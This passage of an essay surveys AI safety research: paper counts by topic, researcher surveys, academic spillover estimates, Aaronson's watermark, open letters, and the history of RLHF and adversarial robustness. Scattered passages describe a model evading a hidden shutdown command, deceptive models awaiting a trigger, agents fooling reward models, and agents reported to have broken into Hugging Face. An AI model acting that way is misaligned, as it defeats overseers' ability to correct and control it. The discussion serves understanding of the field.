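The compilers then searched the full text of the safety papers for links to their own list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers they could retrieve had one, or about 16%. The number of papers with a link grew 30-fold, while the number without one grew from 4 to 804. The compilers think their search missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would still leave the 2026 share below 18%.

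These links are weak evidence of what researchers believe. Google DeepMind's name is on 107 of the papers, and Carla, who works on a safety team for the salary, could have written one of them. A doctoral student who is terrified of AI but is funded by an ordinary university grant would count as having no link. The list also includes Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, so some linked papers are academic too.

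Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, did a similar count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 to see whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They found no safety paper whose abstract named a Black community. Safety papers made up 6.4% of their 2025 total, close to the 6.1% in the other count, though the two counts differ more on topics.

| Topic | LessWrong count, 2019–2026 (2,328 papers) | Silva and Oduro, 2020–2025 (2,182 papers) |
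|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 37 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |

Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally. Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its faults. Control research is the study of how people could use a model safely even if it were trying to cause harm. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents that pursue goals.

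Wentworth would probably see the streetlight effect here, because researchers have crowded into topics where they can run an experiment and report a number. Few have published on scheming or control, which are much closer to what the pessimists fear. But it isn't clear that outsiders are to blame. The LessWrong post doesn't break topics down by backing, but it counts about 600 papers with a link to a safety organisation or funder. It counts only 130 papers, linked or not, on dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming, agent foundations, control and model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it). Even if all 130 were linked, about 470 of the linked papers were on other topics. So at these conferences, researchers with safety links also publish mostly on topics that a sceptic could happily take up.

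They may do their more distinctive work elsewhere. A large part of safety research appears only in preprints, company reports, workshops and blog posts, and the compilers warn against treating their count as a study of the whole field. New topics also start small. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic until interpretability overtook it in 2023, and papers on scheming barely existed at first. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions up to June 2026, finds that money and research attention tend to arrive years apart. The 34 papers on scheming could be the start of a much larger body of research.

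All these numbers depend heavily on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project that tracks research worldwide, uses a very broad definition and searches far more journals and conferences. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* counts about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, while the LessWrong count found 215 from 2019 to 2023. By ETO's definition, the leading producers include many universities, and its *AI safety* page ranks Carnegie Mellon first, with 646 articles from 2019 to 2024.

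### What papers reveal about motives

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined the stated motivations of AI safety papers. They searched two large academic databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and found 2,666. They added 117 more by tracing references from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, applied only to one narrow use, or didn't include a clear need for safe AI in their stated motivation, which left 383.

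They sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data or corrupted images. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which covers privacy violations and the difficulty of seeing inside a model. The smallest dealt with what they call undesirable behaviour, including agents that modify themselves or resist correction. This group contains the few papers that directly discuss extinction. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh adds that about two-thirds of the papers propose or test a practical way to reduce some risk.

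Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of existing safety engineering for aircraft, medicines and nuclear power, and that the field shouldn't make outsiders feel they need to worry about extinction to join it. They don't want research on extinction risk to stop.

The review is good evidence that hundreds of academics have published work on making AI safer without mentioning catastrophe, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noisy data, and many alignment researchers publish on forums that the databases don't cover. The review also describes an earlier field, since its search ended in November 2023. More than 90% of the safety papers in the LessWrong count come from 2024 or later.

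Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on superintelligence by pointing out that safety engineering has always advanced in steps. Early aircraft inspections grew into modern airworthiness rules through decades of learning from failures. That is true, but it won't persuade Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody will survive the decisive failure to learn from it.

A paper's stated reasons may also differ from its author's real ones, because academics write with reviewers' preferences in mind. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) reports an interview with a researcher who cared about a practical problem in the field but couldn't find anywhere to publish on it. The researcher wrote papers about methods instead and "smuggled" the practical work in as an application. An academic who feared human extinction could easily do the same, and a count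 of stated motives would tend to miss them.

Other readers have misjudged motives in a similar way. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* lists research on the safety of transformative AI. Its curators thought Dan Hendrycks's papers were good but borderline for inclusion, because they suspected that somebody would have written them even if nobody worried about transformative AI. One curator guessed that a later review would drop them for being "too near-term-motivated". Hendrycks went on to write the guide with 15 questions about existential risk.

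This is also hard to automate. Silva and Oduro had a language model rate how central safety or ethics was to each paper it had selected, and removed those in which it was only a side note. A second model agreed on 85% of the papers in a sample, but most papers passed, so the models would often have agreed by chance. A standard correction for this gives a score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Working out from an abstract whether the author believes in an AI catastrophe would be much harder, particularly as 37% of the safety abstracts don't describe any harm.

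Academics who study present harms rarely write papers with academics who study safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The divide may be softer than this implies, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both camps. Still, safety researchers will often have to learn of useful ideas from the ethics side through reading rather than from a co-author.

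### Leech's estimate of accidental help

Gavin Leech, then a doctoral student, tried to estimate in 2020 how much all this work might add up to. Effective altruists often said that AI safety was badly neglected, and supported this by counting only the people who worked on it explicitly. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech also counted academics whose research might help without their meaning it to. His formula for the share of academic AI research that is relevant to safety is:

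SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- **C** is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable.
- **CS** is the share of that capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety, for example by making a system harder to confuse with noise.
- **S** is the share of AI research that aims at short-term safety directly.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of AGI.

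Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. This example uses 90,000 and four invented percentages: 80% for C, 5% for CS, 2% for S and 20% for SL. The first half of the formula gives 0.8% and the second gives 0.4%, for a total of 1.2%, or 1,080 researchers.

Leech assumed that academics who contribute to AI safety unintentionally are 80% less effective than researchers who are trying to solve the problem, and he meant this to be a harsh discount. That leaves the equivalent of 216 focused researchers. A review of explicit safety research in 2019 covered about 110 people. On these inputs, academics were unintentionally contributing about twice as much as the researchers working on safety deliberately.

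The answer is very sensitive to SL, the share of short-term safety work that carries over to AGI, because SL appears in both halves of the formula. If SL is only 2%, the total falls from 216 to about 22. If short-term safety and AGI safety have nothing in common, it falls to zero, as Leech recognised. Two-thirds of the total in this example comes from people who are making AI more capable. One reader objected that mainstream research tends to speed up capabilities at least as much as safety, so some of this accidental help might do more harm than good.

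Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right, but he thought it more likely that the discount should be much bigger. He believed that alignment probably needs very focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with the core problems. He guessed that the explicit safety community had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also noted that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from about two decades, and he named two from the safety community in a single year that seemed more significant.

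Leech replied that the nine were just those he had come across, and that there must be many more if even he could think of nine. He agreed that measuring the value of people's contributions would be better than counting people, and asked whether anyone had reviewed the field that way. He also agreed that accidental help might be much less useful for some parts of the problem than for others, but he was reluctant to add this to a model that already had so many numbers to choose.

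Shlegeris's guess can be applied to the same example. If 110 focused researchers produced 70% of the value and 1,080 academics produced the other 30%, each academic produced about 4% as much value as a focused researcher, a discount of about 96%.

All this depends on how much less useful someone's work on a relevant topic will be if they don't know that AI might be an existential risk. Another commenter, Vojta, raised this question and could imagine a loss of only 10%, but wouldn't have been very surprised by 98%.

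| Discount | Where it comes from | Equivalent focused researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Vojta's low figure | 972 |
| 80% | Leech | 216 |
| 96% | Worked out from Shlegeris's guess | 47 |
| 98% | Vojta's high figure | 22 |

In the top row of the table, people who have never considered the risk argument do nearly nine times as much as the 110 who have. In the bottom row, they do a fifth as much. Nobody in the discussion had data to show which estimate was right. After reading the replies, Leech concluded that his argument was sound even though his numbers were wrong.

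Academia seems large enough that even a small fraction of it matters, but focused researchers are still needed. As one reader pointed out, many biologists study animals and some of their findings help animal welfare, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare gets enough attention. The comparison between academia and focused researchers is also out of date. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the number of people working full time on technical AI safety at about 600, and academic AI research has grown as well.

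Vojta's question concerns both understanding and belief, because someone who has never heard of the risk lacks both. An academic who had studied the argument and rejected it might deserve a much smaller discount. Even if the discount is close to 98%, Vojta didn't think safety researchers should ignore academia. They could gain a great deal by getting more academics to work on the problem for the right reasons.

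### Public money and proofs

Public bodies and non-profits fund more AI research than companies do. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) finds that Big Tech funded only 10% of the papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. A government research council is unlikely to ask applicants how likely they think an AI catastrophe is.

Governments have funded practical AI safety work for years, although many people who worry about extinction paid little attention to it. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* cites Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the University of York's work on safe autonomous systems. The commenter compares this work to the hazard analysis that an aircraft goes through before regulators let it fly, except that the aircraft now contains AI. The commenter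 expected new public money to go to similar work and to making chatbots refuse to explain how to build a bomb, but probably not to aligning a fully autonomous agent with the interests of all humanity.

Stanford's Center for AI Safety is a good example of this tradition. When Leech looked at it in 2020, it didn't mention AGI or alignment, yet it worked on many of the topics that alignment researchers cared about. Stanford is also among the universities trying to apply formal methods to AI, which means proving mathematically that a program obeys a written specification. A successful proof is much stronger than a test because it covers every case that the specification describes. Mina's 1,000 unwatched tasks can show only that a model rarely cheats on tasks like those.

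A team can write down precisely the rule that a drone must always stay at least 50 metres from other aircraft, then try to prove that the drone's software follows it. But another commenter on Leech's post pointed out that nobody knows how to write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", or even for recognising kittens. Without a specification, even the best proof technique can't be applied. The commenter believed that people such as Christiano and Hubinger were working on this problem because they had thought hard about how an advanced AI might go wrong.

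Some public money has paid for criticism of the field. UK Research and Innovation, the British government's research funder, supported *AI Safety for Everyone* through an arts and humanities grant and a doctoral programme in language processing. People who worry about catastrophic risk can also fund researchers who don't. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extinction risk, funded a round of AI safety grants in 2015. Several went to academics outside the effective altruism movement, who have since worked in areas that may be relevant.

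These cases show that funders can get respectable safety research from universities without asking what anyone believes. But we can't tell from them how much more the same money would have achieved if it had gone to people trying to prevent catastrophe.

### What journals and conferences reward

*The role of academia in AI Safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for academic publishing because writing a paper forces researchers to turn a vague worry into a concrete problem, and reviewers then tell them whether they have solved it. Universities also have experienced people who can train beginners. The essay argues that academia, though slow, bureaucratic and obsessed with status, is still better than "castles in the air".

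A critic in the comments replied that the need to publish pushes people towards current systems and smaller problems they can finish quickly. Another sceptic, in the discussion of academia's growing role, said that authors at serious AI conferences are usually expected to show that something works or to explain a known phenomenon with theory. A student who wrote only about aligning superintelligence would struggle to publish enough for a dissertation.

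Research on science in general gives the critics some support. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which evaluators were randomly assigned to research proposals and gave highly novel ones lower scores. This suggests that unusual ideas about how to align an AI could also be scored lower, whether or not they are good.

The harshest assessment is *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 post by a former financial trader who used an AI model to summarise nearly 4,000 papers. The trader concluded that most weren't substantive and were written mainly to build academic reputations rather than to prevent a catastrophe. The resulting database is useful, but this conclusion is the impression of somebody who had been learning about the field for about a month. It also assumes that people who want a reputation can't produce anything that helps.

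Researchers outside universities also face pressure to choose publishable problems. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, from Leech's organisation Arb Research, aims to include early and obscure work but, by its own account, mostly fails and captures "legible work on legible problems".

One participant in the forum discussion suggested that the safety community create the ImageNet of alignment and leave academics to build the AlexNet. ImageNet was a huge collection of labelled pictures that let researchers compete to build the best image classifier, and AlexNet was the neural network that won in 2012 and transformed the field. Under this division of labour, people who understand the risk argument would choose the problem, and everyone else could work on it for whatever reason they liked.

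The idea is attractive but may be hard to carry out. Another participant replied that in such a young field, anyone who can state the problem clearly may already have done the hardest part. Universities also don't always lead once a problem is clear. Chris Olah and his colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic made much of the early progress in working out what individual parts of a neural network do. Defenders of academia answered that two of the best-known methods for explaining a model's decisions, LIME and SHAP, came from universities.

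One pessimistic commenter predicted that most academic safety research would be flawed, focus too much on the near term, or accidentally speed up AI, but that 0.05% of it might turn out to be critical. That would be about one paper so far by the LessWrong count, or more than 20 by ETO's. The commenter also wanted somebody to build a better way of finding such papers.

Funders can improve the odds by choosing carefully what they pay for. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* suspected that a university would gladly accept money for a professorship in AGI safety, let the professor carry on as before, and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. A funder giving a grant for a specific project can at least read the proposal first and ask how the project would deal with an AI that hides its goals.

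## What lab safety teams show

Most safety staff at AI companies take the possibility of catastrophe seriously, but they disagree widely about how likely it is.

### From 2% to 98%

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a short survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at places including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and 44 replied. He asked them to estimate the chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and the chance that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. The median estimates were 20% and 30%, and individual estimates for both questions ranged from about 2% to 98%.

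The answers differed sharply by employer. On the second question, everyone who named MIRI as their affiliation answered at least 66%, while everyone who named OpenAI answered at most 30%. There were only 11 of them, and they may have joined organisations that already shared their views or picked up the views of their colleagues. Still, both groups did safety research for a living despite the gap between their estimates.

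One of the OpenAI researchers gave about 2% to both questions, and added that safety work requires taking even low probabilities seriously. This is close to the position of Tunde, the invented researcher who works on the problem because so much is at stake. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a similar claim more than a 10% chance, but only 11 of the 19 who qualified in his survey did so.

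*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) covers much the same community. In August 2020, 75 of the 135 researchers surveyed replied, and their median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10%. The question covered more ways for things to go wrong than Bensinger's did, so the answers should have been higher, but they were lower. Differences in wording and in who replied can evidently halve the result.

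In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024 about whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed with it. One of those two, Alex Turner, said the story was based on AI systems taking requests too literally, whereas language models usually grasp what people mean. He thought an AI might take over only because a human had told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried about a permanent concentration of wealth and power, which she put at around 5%.

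Nine of the 17 participants thought the field had relied too heavily on abstract theoretical arguments. McLean approached only people who were at least somewhat convinced that AI is an existential risk, which excluded the firmest sceptics. Nobody from MIRI was available, so some of the firmest pessimists are also missing, and the full range of opinion is probably wider than in this sample.

The closest recent equivalent is a February 2026 survey by the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in the field, not all of whom work at AI companies. The 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a particular outlook, which is a good reason not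 to treat the median as the view of the whole field.

When asked where the field should put more or less effort, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, the respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, though those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more. Only 15% put technical safety research among the three areas that most needed significantly more resources. The respondents had accepted that AI could end in catastrophe, but many would still have advised a newcomer to do something other than alignment research.

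Safety staff are unusually worried about existential risk, even within the industry. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% of surveyed AI researchers who named existential risk as their main worry made up about the same share in companies as in universities. So working at an AI company doesn't seem to make people much more worried. Hiring probably explains part of why safety staff differ, since Richard Ngo, another of the people McLean interviewed, complains in *Big Picture AI Safety* that the field favours people who are concerned about AI risk when it gives out jobs and grants.

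### Aaronson's watermark

Scott Aaronson had neither endorsed nor dismissed the risk argument when he joined OpenAI, where he spent two years on what became its superalignment team. His best-known contribution there was a way to watermark text so that its maker can later recognise it.

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one at random. (It really chooses among fragments of words, but whole words will do here.) Suppose that after "The weather was" it gives "lovely" 50%, "awful" 30% and "mild" 20%. Aaronson's method leaves these probabilities alone and replaces the random choice with one that only looks random:

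1. A secret key, combined with the preceding words, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each candidate word.
2. The software raises each number to the power of one divided by the word's probability.
3. It writes the word with the highest result.

If the numbers are 0.4 for "lovely", 0.7 for "awful" and 0.6 for "mild", the results are 0.16, 0.30 and 0.08, so the model writes "awful". Different preceding words would produce different numbers, and over many such choices the model would still choose "lovely" half the time. The writing therefore doesn't get worse, and a reader without the key sees nothing odd.

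Someone with the key can work out the number for every word in a document. If a person wrote it, the numbers will average about 0.5, because the person knew nothing about the key. If the model wrote it, the numbers will average about 0.73 for choices like the one above, because the model favoured words with high numbers. The difference is unmistakable over a few hundred such choices. The method fails when the model has to write the expected word whatever its number, as when it recites a famous speech. A student can also defeat it by asking for an essay in French and putting it through a translation program.

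OpenAI never used the method. Aaronson says in *Theory and AI Alignment* that the company worried, among other things, that customers would hate the idea and switch to a competitor. Google DeepMind has built something very similar into its Gemini models as part of SynthID, though he complains that DeepMind rarely lets people use the detector.

Some of Aaronson's alignment colleagues had a different objection to watermarking. They told him they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not undergraduates from cheating on term papers. Aaronson replies that watermarking raises a more general question, whether anyone can make an AI's outputs always recognisable. Other theorists, including Boaz Barak, are trying to mark the ideas in a text instead of the exact words, so that the mark would survive translation and paraphrase.

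His colleagues had a point. For now, the watermark is a clever solution to a present harm, but it would help people trace a hostile AI only if the AI couldn't rewrite its own messages or switch off the software that applies the mark. Nobody has shown how to guarantee either condition.

Aaronson's later work is much closer to what his colleagues fear. He now runs a group at the University of Texas at Austin with a three-year grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Among other questions, the group studies whether developers could hide a shutdown command in a model so well that the model couldn't find it. Even if they could, Aaronson points out, the model might get rid of the command without finding it, by wrapping itself in code that blocks anything resembling a shutdown or by training a second AI that lacks the command. So he wants a definition of a hidden command that a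 model could remove only by damaging abilities it would otherwise keep.

Paul Christiano considers a neural network that takes 100 yes-or-no inputs and produces 50 numbers, and calls an input dangerous if all 50 numbers are negative. In a random network, each number is about as likely to be negative as positive, so around a million billion inputs would be dangerous. A network with no dangerous inputs would be an astonishing coincidence. Christiano conjectures that whenever this happens, some reasonably compact piece of evidence would let people confirm it with high confidence without trying every input.

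This bears on Hubinger's worry that a deceptive model could wait for a signal its trainers can't produce. If the conjecture is right and applies to real models, developers might one day confirm that no such signal exists. Aaronson suspects it's wrong, and that some networks are safe for no reason anyone could ever find. He and an undergraduate, John Dunbar, haven't settled the question, but they have worked out which kinds of random network it makes sense for. In some designs, a random network gives nearly the same output whatever the input, so the question is pointless.

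Aaronson says that after several years he still has no systematic account of what theorists can contribute, only a collection of examples, and he invites alignment researchers to bring his group their problems. He could do serious work on the conjecture without sharing Christiano's fears, which supports the view that understanding the arguments is enough. But the conjecture came from Christiano, who has worried about losing control of AI for many years.

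Barak also joined OpenAI with similar views. He and Edelman had argued in 2022 that AI wouldn't take over the world. At the company, he helped develop deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason through written safety rules before it answers. The method fits his expectation, repeated in 2025, that dangerous behaviour will appear gradually. It also improves chatbots, because a model that reasons about the rules can refuse a request for a bomb recipe while still answering innocent questions that sound alarming.

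### Safety work that sells

Jessica Dai's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *The Artificiality of Alignment*, argues that this kind of overlap should make people suspicious. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe superintelligence as a grave danger, and people worried about that danger developed many of the companies' alignment methods. Yet Dai writes that the main methods are "almost exactly tailored to build better products". The companies use feedback on a model's answers to make it more helpful, harmless and honest, which Dai compares to running a focus group.

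Dai has two main objections to treating this training as protection against catastrophe. First, the companies have to decide whose idea of "harmless" to use, and it's easier to choose values that make a generally useful product than values that would prevent a disaster. Second, the training mostly changes how a chatbot sounds. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they used no slurs but still gave stereotypes: "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy and studious with demanding parents.

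Dai thinks most people at OpenAI are sincere in their worry, but that a company has aims of its own, always including revenue. If she's right, hiring more believers won't prevent the drift that Wentworth describes, because it happens at the level of the company.

Her evidence is mostly the overlap between safety work and commercial work, which has an innocent explanation. A model that does what people want is easier to sell and, in at least some respects, safer, so the two goals will often call for the same work. Some of the researchers who trained models on human feedback also saw that training as only a first step. Cases where safety and sales conflict, such as the watermark, are more informative. The watermark would have protected the public at some risk to the product, and OpenAI did not release it, even though the company employed a team devoted to the dangers of superintelligence.

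Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained publicly that the company was putting products ahead of safety. Few people in the industry could have been more convinced of the danger or better placed to act on it, but he concluded that he couldn't get the support his team needed. He moved to Anthropic and kept working on alignment.

Companies do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some development of new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, has since written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". But many people at OpenAI had believed the risk argument for years, and the pause came only after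 an attack on another company. An executive who had never heard of the argument might well have paused development after such an attack too.

### Leaving, staying and signing

Belief in the risk argument can have large effects beyond published research. A group of researchers who thought OpenAI wasn't careful enough left and founded Anthropic, and concern about safety also contributed to the founding of OpenAI and DeepMind. Five of the people McLean interviewed thought the existence of these three companies was probably bad, because they may have sped up the race to build AGI. Daniel Filan compared them to three giant oil companies founded by people terrified of climate change. If the five are right, the most important effect of belief in the risk argument so far may have been to increase the risk.

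In September 2026, three well-informed people responded to the same fear in different ways. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that drew more than 110 million views, accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger publicly backed him and said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, but stayed at the company. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, but now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee.

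An employer who knew only what these men believed couldn't have predicted which of them would leave. Coxon may have given up a great deal by leaving, so his decision is good evidence that he meant what he said, but it is almost no evidence about whether his research was better than that of a colleague who stayed. Resignations can also change what a safety team believes. If the most frightened people tend to leave, the remaining team will be calmer, whether or not it has better reason to be.

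In July 2026, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which let many more people act on their worries without giving up their jobs. The signatories warned that companies may soon automate much of AI research and that the resulting systems could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

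The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures a day after the letter appeared. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. He also quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn employee numbers, of the share of staff who had signed at each company: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. The fivefold gap between Anthropic and Google is not a reliable measure of how much their staff differ in worry, because the LinkedIn figures are rough, some people who agree with a letter never sign it, and signing is much easier when your chief executive has already done so, as Anthropic's had.

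akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. It includes many of the safety researchers who disagree with one another about the risk. Barak signed, and so did Hubinger, Shah, Carlsmith, Leike and, six weeks before he resigned, Coxon. But it also includes recruiters, a network engineer, a labour economist and people in sales, so nobody can use it as a survey of safety teams.

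The letter's wording let them all sign. Fortune (2026) called it careful and slightly vague, and thezvi thinks its organisers were right to leave the exact danger unstated, since people could then support it without endorsing any particular view of the risk. It resembles the agreements Stix and Maas recommend, in which people settle on an action and set aside their reasons. Soares was more critical. He asked what people would think of engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge was fairly likely or almost certain to collapse, and who began their joint statement by saying it could make commutes dramatically better.

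The signatories' comments show that people with very different views could accept the wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival depends on coordinating to slow down. His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, doesn't favour stopping and looks forward to a galaxy that people share with many artificial superintelligences. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind gave the reason closest to safety research, which is that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

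Mina could have written that sentence and signed the letter, because preparing for a danger doesn't require thinking it likely. Joel could have signed the letter without being able to say what the tools were for. To find out whether belief improves research, someone would have to record what a large group of safety researchers believed and then judge the work they did over the next several years. Bensinger's 2021 survey would have been a good start, but he removed the names before publishing the answers.

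## Whether work done for other reasons has helped against catastrophic risk

Without a long-term study of safety researchers, the next best approach is to trace the methods AI companies use today back to the people who invented them. If those people were not trying to reduce catastrophic risk, their work has transferred from one purpose to another. Three lines of research are old enough to trace this way: learning from human feedback, adversarial robustness and interpretability.

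### From Tetris to ChatGPT

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) let people teach a program to play Tetris by telling it whether each move was good or bad. The program learned to predict the trainer's reaction, then made the move with the highest predicted approval. By its third game it was clearing about 66 lines, while the other learning programs in the comparison were clearing five or none at that stage. Three of the four others eventually overtook it, and after 3,000 games the best one cleared more than 580,000 lines a game.

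Knox and Stone wanted to save time, reduce wear on robots from trial and error, and let people without technical training teach a machine. They also noticed that some goals, such as driving fast while staying on the road and avoiding obstacles, are hard to write down. They treated this difficulty as a practical inconvenience, though it also underlies the second step of the risk argument.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had a different reason to care about learning from human preferences. They link it to concerns that AI systems might pursue goals that conflict with human values, and they cite Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the risk argument to a wide audience. They acknowledge following the basic approach of earlier researchers. Their contribution was to scale it up from machines with about four moving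 parts to simulated robots with dozens.

Their method repeats four steps:

1. An agent acts in a simulated world, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips of one or two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
4. The agent trains to get high scores from the reward model.

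The reward model predicts people's choices from its scores, using a formula much like the one behind chess ratings. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*). A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Since people make mistakes, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one choice in ten was random, which lowers the two percentages to 71% and 91%.

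A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback, even though nobody knew how to write a suitable reward for it by hand. This made learning from human feedback look practical.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models, and Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with making ChatGPT's success possible. In his example of what this kind of training changes, a raw language model continuing the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" names George W. Bush, then moves on to gambling law and plant breeders' rights. A model with the extra training answers in two sentences. By the book's September 2026 edition, human feedback was only one part of that training, mainly shaping style and preferences that are hard to measure, while newer methods reward a model for answers that software can check.

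Academics proposed training AI on human feedback, people worried about catastrophe made it work on hard problems, and companies used it to build a hugely popular product. People disagree about whether this made anyone safer. In a comment on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), which defends the work, one critic guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI, mostly because of human feedback. Christiano thought that training on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently launched without training on human feedback and behaved so badly that he considered it commercially unviable.

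Christiano and the critic disagreed less by the end. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised a year's AI investment by 2–5%, and he guessed that holding it back would have delayed advanced AI by one to four weeks. Nobody can measure such a delay. But if the critic is even roughly right, one of the most influential methods developed by people who feared a catastrophe also made dangerous AI likely to arrive slightly sooner.

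The method is also a weak guarantee of safety. The reward model only approximates what people want, and an agent that trains against it for too long will find behaviour that scores well but that people wouldn't like, which Lambert calls over-optimisation. Christiano and colleagues had already seen a version of it in 2017, and found that collecting fresh feedback during training helped. But fresh feedback can't help with faults that people don't notice, so a chatbot's politeness and helpfulness are weak evidence of how it would behave when nobody could check its work.

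### Fooling image classifiers, then chatbots

In 2013, Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and his colleagues found that they could make an image classifier misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to see. They called this an "intriguing" property of neural networks. Someone who can inspect the classifier can find such a change by working out whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would make a mistake more likely, adjusting the picture a little in that direction, and repeating. In a common version of the test, no pixel's brightness may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

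Academics published many papers on these attacks, although for a long time it was unclear whether the attacks mattered in practice. For example, a vandal who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead.

People who worried about catastrophe saw a use for this research but didn't always say so. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues presented robustness as one of several open problems in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a paper for academics. A later post in the *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, which Hendrycks co-wrote, explains that much of that audience would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, and then covers many of the same problems in terms of that risk. A reader who relied only on the 2021 paper could have spent years on robustness without knowing why Hendrycks thought it mattered so much.

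One reason is that a reward model is a neural network that someone might fool. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list this among common arguments for robustness research, though they distrust all such arguments without measurements. An agent trained to get high scores from an easily fooled reward model may itself become the attacker, learning to fool the model much as Szegedy's altered pictures fooled a classifier.

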